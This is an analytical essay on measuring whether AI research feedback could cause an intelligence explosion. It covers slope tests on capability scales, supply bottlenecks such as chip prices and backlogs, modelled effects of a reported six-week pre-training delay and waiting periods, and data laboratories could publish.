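dI/dt = 0.5·I·(1 + I/1,000,000)

After 14 years capability is about 1,000 and the slope is 1.001, so even perfect data would look like ordinary exponential growth, although capability becomes infinite in year 27.6. Conversely, if the monthly growth rate is 10 percent, then 20, then 30 and so on, the slope is always above 1, but capability is finite at every date.

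Ord still counts a slope above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests looking at how the slope has been changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

Outside inputs can also produce a high slope without feedback. Suppose p is 0, and the rate of improvement grows by 10 percent a year only because budgets grow at that rate. If capability starts at ten times the yearly gain, it also grows by 10 percent a year, and the slope is 1. If budget growth then speeds up, the slope rises above 1.

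### How the scale changes the answer

Multiplying capability by a positive number leaves the slope unchanged, as Jafari and colleagues say, but adding a constant changes it, which they deny. If the slope for I is p, the slope for I + b is p·(I + b)/I. The table shows the effect when I grows exponentially, so that p is 1.

| I | Slope using I − 0.5 | Slope using I | Slope using I + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
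| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 1 | 1.01 |

Adding a constant to a capability score cannot create or prevent a real blow-up, and it changes the slope less as capability grows. But the zero point of the score is usually arbitrary, and an analyst has to use today's scores, at which the effect can still be large. When I is 5, moving the zero by one unit changes the slope as much as the difference that takes 155 observations to detect.

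The standard scale in the paper sets capability to zero at a reference date, so log I is undefined then. The slope is low for some time afterwards, however strong the feedback is. If p is 1.2 on another scale and the analyst subtracts the reference level from every score, the slope stays below 1 until capability on the original scale reaches six times the reference level. A company that kept moving the reference date forward might never observe a slope above 1.

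Because the standard scale has a maximum, a singularity on it is possible only under Jafari and colleagues' second definition. Under that definition, the rate of improvement becomes infinite while capability stays finite. A slope above 1 does not indicate this kind of singularity, because k·I^p is finite at every finite I.

Other scales can go to infinity even when nothing dramatic has happened. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. Suppose the error rate falls linearly over a year, from one mistake every ten hours to zero. The average time between mistakes is then 10/(1−t) hours, with t in years, and the slope test gives exactly 2. The blow-up date is only the date when the system stops making mistakes on these tasks. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

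METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer tasks in the benchmark, however long the tasks were. It could still be poor at learning from few examples, continuing to learn after training, or creative work.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by following the whole research loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI to more research effort. If they define capability as e raised to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1 percent increase in effective compute raises capability by about 6.5 percent. If they use a tenth of the index as the exponent, the same increase raises capability by about 0.65 percent, but each percent of capability then raises research effort ten times as much. The product of the two effects is the same, so the comparison of a 9 percent gain per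 index point with a 15 percent threshold does not depend on how they scale capability.

### Prices, queues and idle capacity

Researchers can learn a lot about which limits bind from what companies pay extra for, wait for and leave unused, without needing a scale for measuring AI capability.

A rising price for something that normally gets cheaper is a strong sign of scarcity, as when rental prices for old Nvidia chips rose in early 2026. Estimating how much more suppliers charge as orders grow is harder. Jafari and colleagues would use the slope of log price against log quantity. Chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year while a dollar has bought 41 percent more operations each year, which gives a slope of −0.38. This plot mixes the effect of growing demand with that of improving chips, so the negative slope doesn't show that bigger orders make chips cheaper.

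Waiting times show whether supply is keeping up with demand. If a factory can deliver 100,000 chips a month and customers order 120,000, the backlog grows by 20,000 a month and each month adds six days to the wait. In the model of Jafari and colleagues, suppliers deliver a fixed fraction of the backlog each month, so the average wait never changes and can't reveal a shortage. Real backlogs can overstate a shortage, because customers who fear one may order more than they need.

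Idle capacity is the clearest evidence that a limit does not bind. If chips sit in storage while a site waits for its grid connection, buying more chips will not help that site. Money can also go unused. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter of 2026 partly because of late deliveries, which a bigger budget would not have sped up.

Spending shares can show how much each input matters. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of research spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If experiments take 60 percent of the budget, 1 percent more experimental compute raises research effort by 0.6 percent. This assumes the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the market price. If it cannot buy as many chips as it wants, an extra chip is worth more to it than the market price, and the spending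 share understates how scarce chips are.

### Changing one input at a time

The most direct test is to change one input and measure how progress changes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

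Managers would have to answer very accurately. The table shows how much extra compute raises research effort at different elasticities of substitution between researchers and compute. It assumes that the two inputs start with equal weight and that doubling both doubles research effort.

| Elasticity of substitution | With twice the compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
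| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.82-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.16-fold |
| 2 | 1.46-fold | 4.33-fold |

An explosion with a fixed stock of chips is far more plausible if the elasticity is 2 than if it is 0.5, but managers' answers about doubling compute differ by only 10 percent between the two cases. Asking about ten times the compute separates the cases much better, although few managers will have experienced such a change.

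### A six-week delay in training

Companies sometimes change an input for reasons of their own. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

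In that model, the starting date of one training run hardly binds. If the run starts 42 days late while the company's other research continues, the final date is only about 2 to 3 days later, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay.

Waiting periods have a much larger effect in the same model. During a waiting period, a company is not allowed to use a new model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, if applied to every small model improvement from January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

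The difference makes sense if generation time is the scarcer input. Postponing one run causes a single delay, whereas a waiting period lengthens every round of the feedback loop. But the estimates come from a model, so they depend on its assumptions and don't measure the delay's actual effect.

The delay is also a poor experiment because a staffing change could equally explain any slowdown in progress. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to other projects, including alignment. Even without that change, an effect of two or three days would be too small to detect.

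*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely changes when the technology arrives.

Anthropic has also committed to try the 14-day waiting period. This could be a better test, because it repeats with each new model and the predicted effect is larger.

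### Data that laboratories could publish

Outsiders cannot run most of these tests, because the necessary figures are private. Cunningham and colleagues list data they think companies could feasibly share, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. The table combines the main items.

| Data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024, including later training stages | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
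| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | How much progress depends on growing compute |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, with prices | Growth in research effort and the importance of each input |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | The contribution of human labour |
| Spending on training data | Growth in the data supply |
| Randomised trials of newer models' effect on researchers' productivity | The strength of the research loop |
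| Performance of AI working alone on real training problems | How much research AI can do without people |
| Changes in financing costs as models improve | The strength of the economic loops |
| Generation times for pre-training and reinforcement learning | How fast the loop could run |

The largest gap in the data is the compute that companies use to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on it. Estimating the return to research would take more than one year of figures, because it depends on growth rates.

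Their list does not include delivery times or idle capacity. Jafari and colleagues propose that operators continuously record how heavily a site uses its chips and how much cooling capacity it has left. Combined with delivery times for chips and grid connections, these records could show which resource is limiting a site without an estimate of p.
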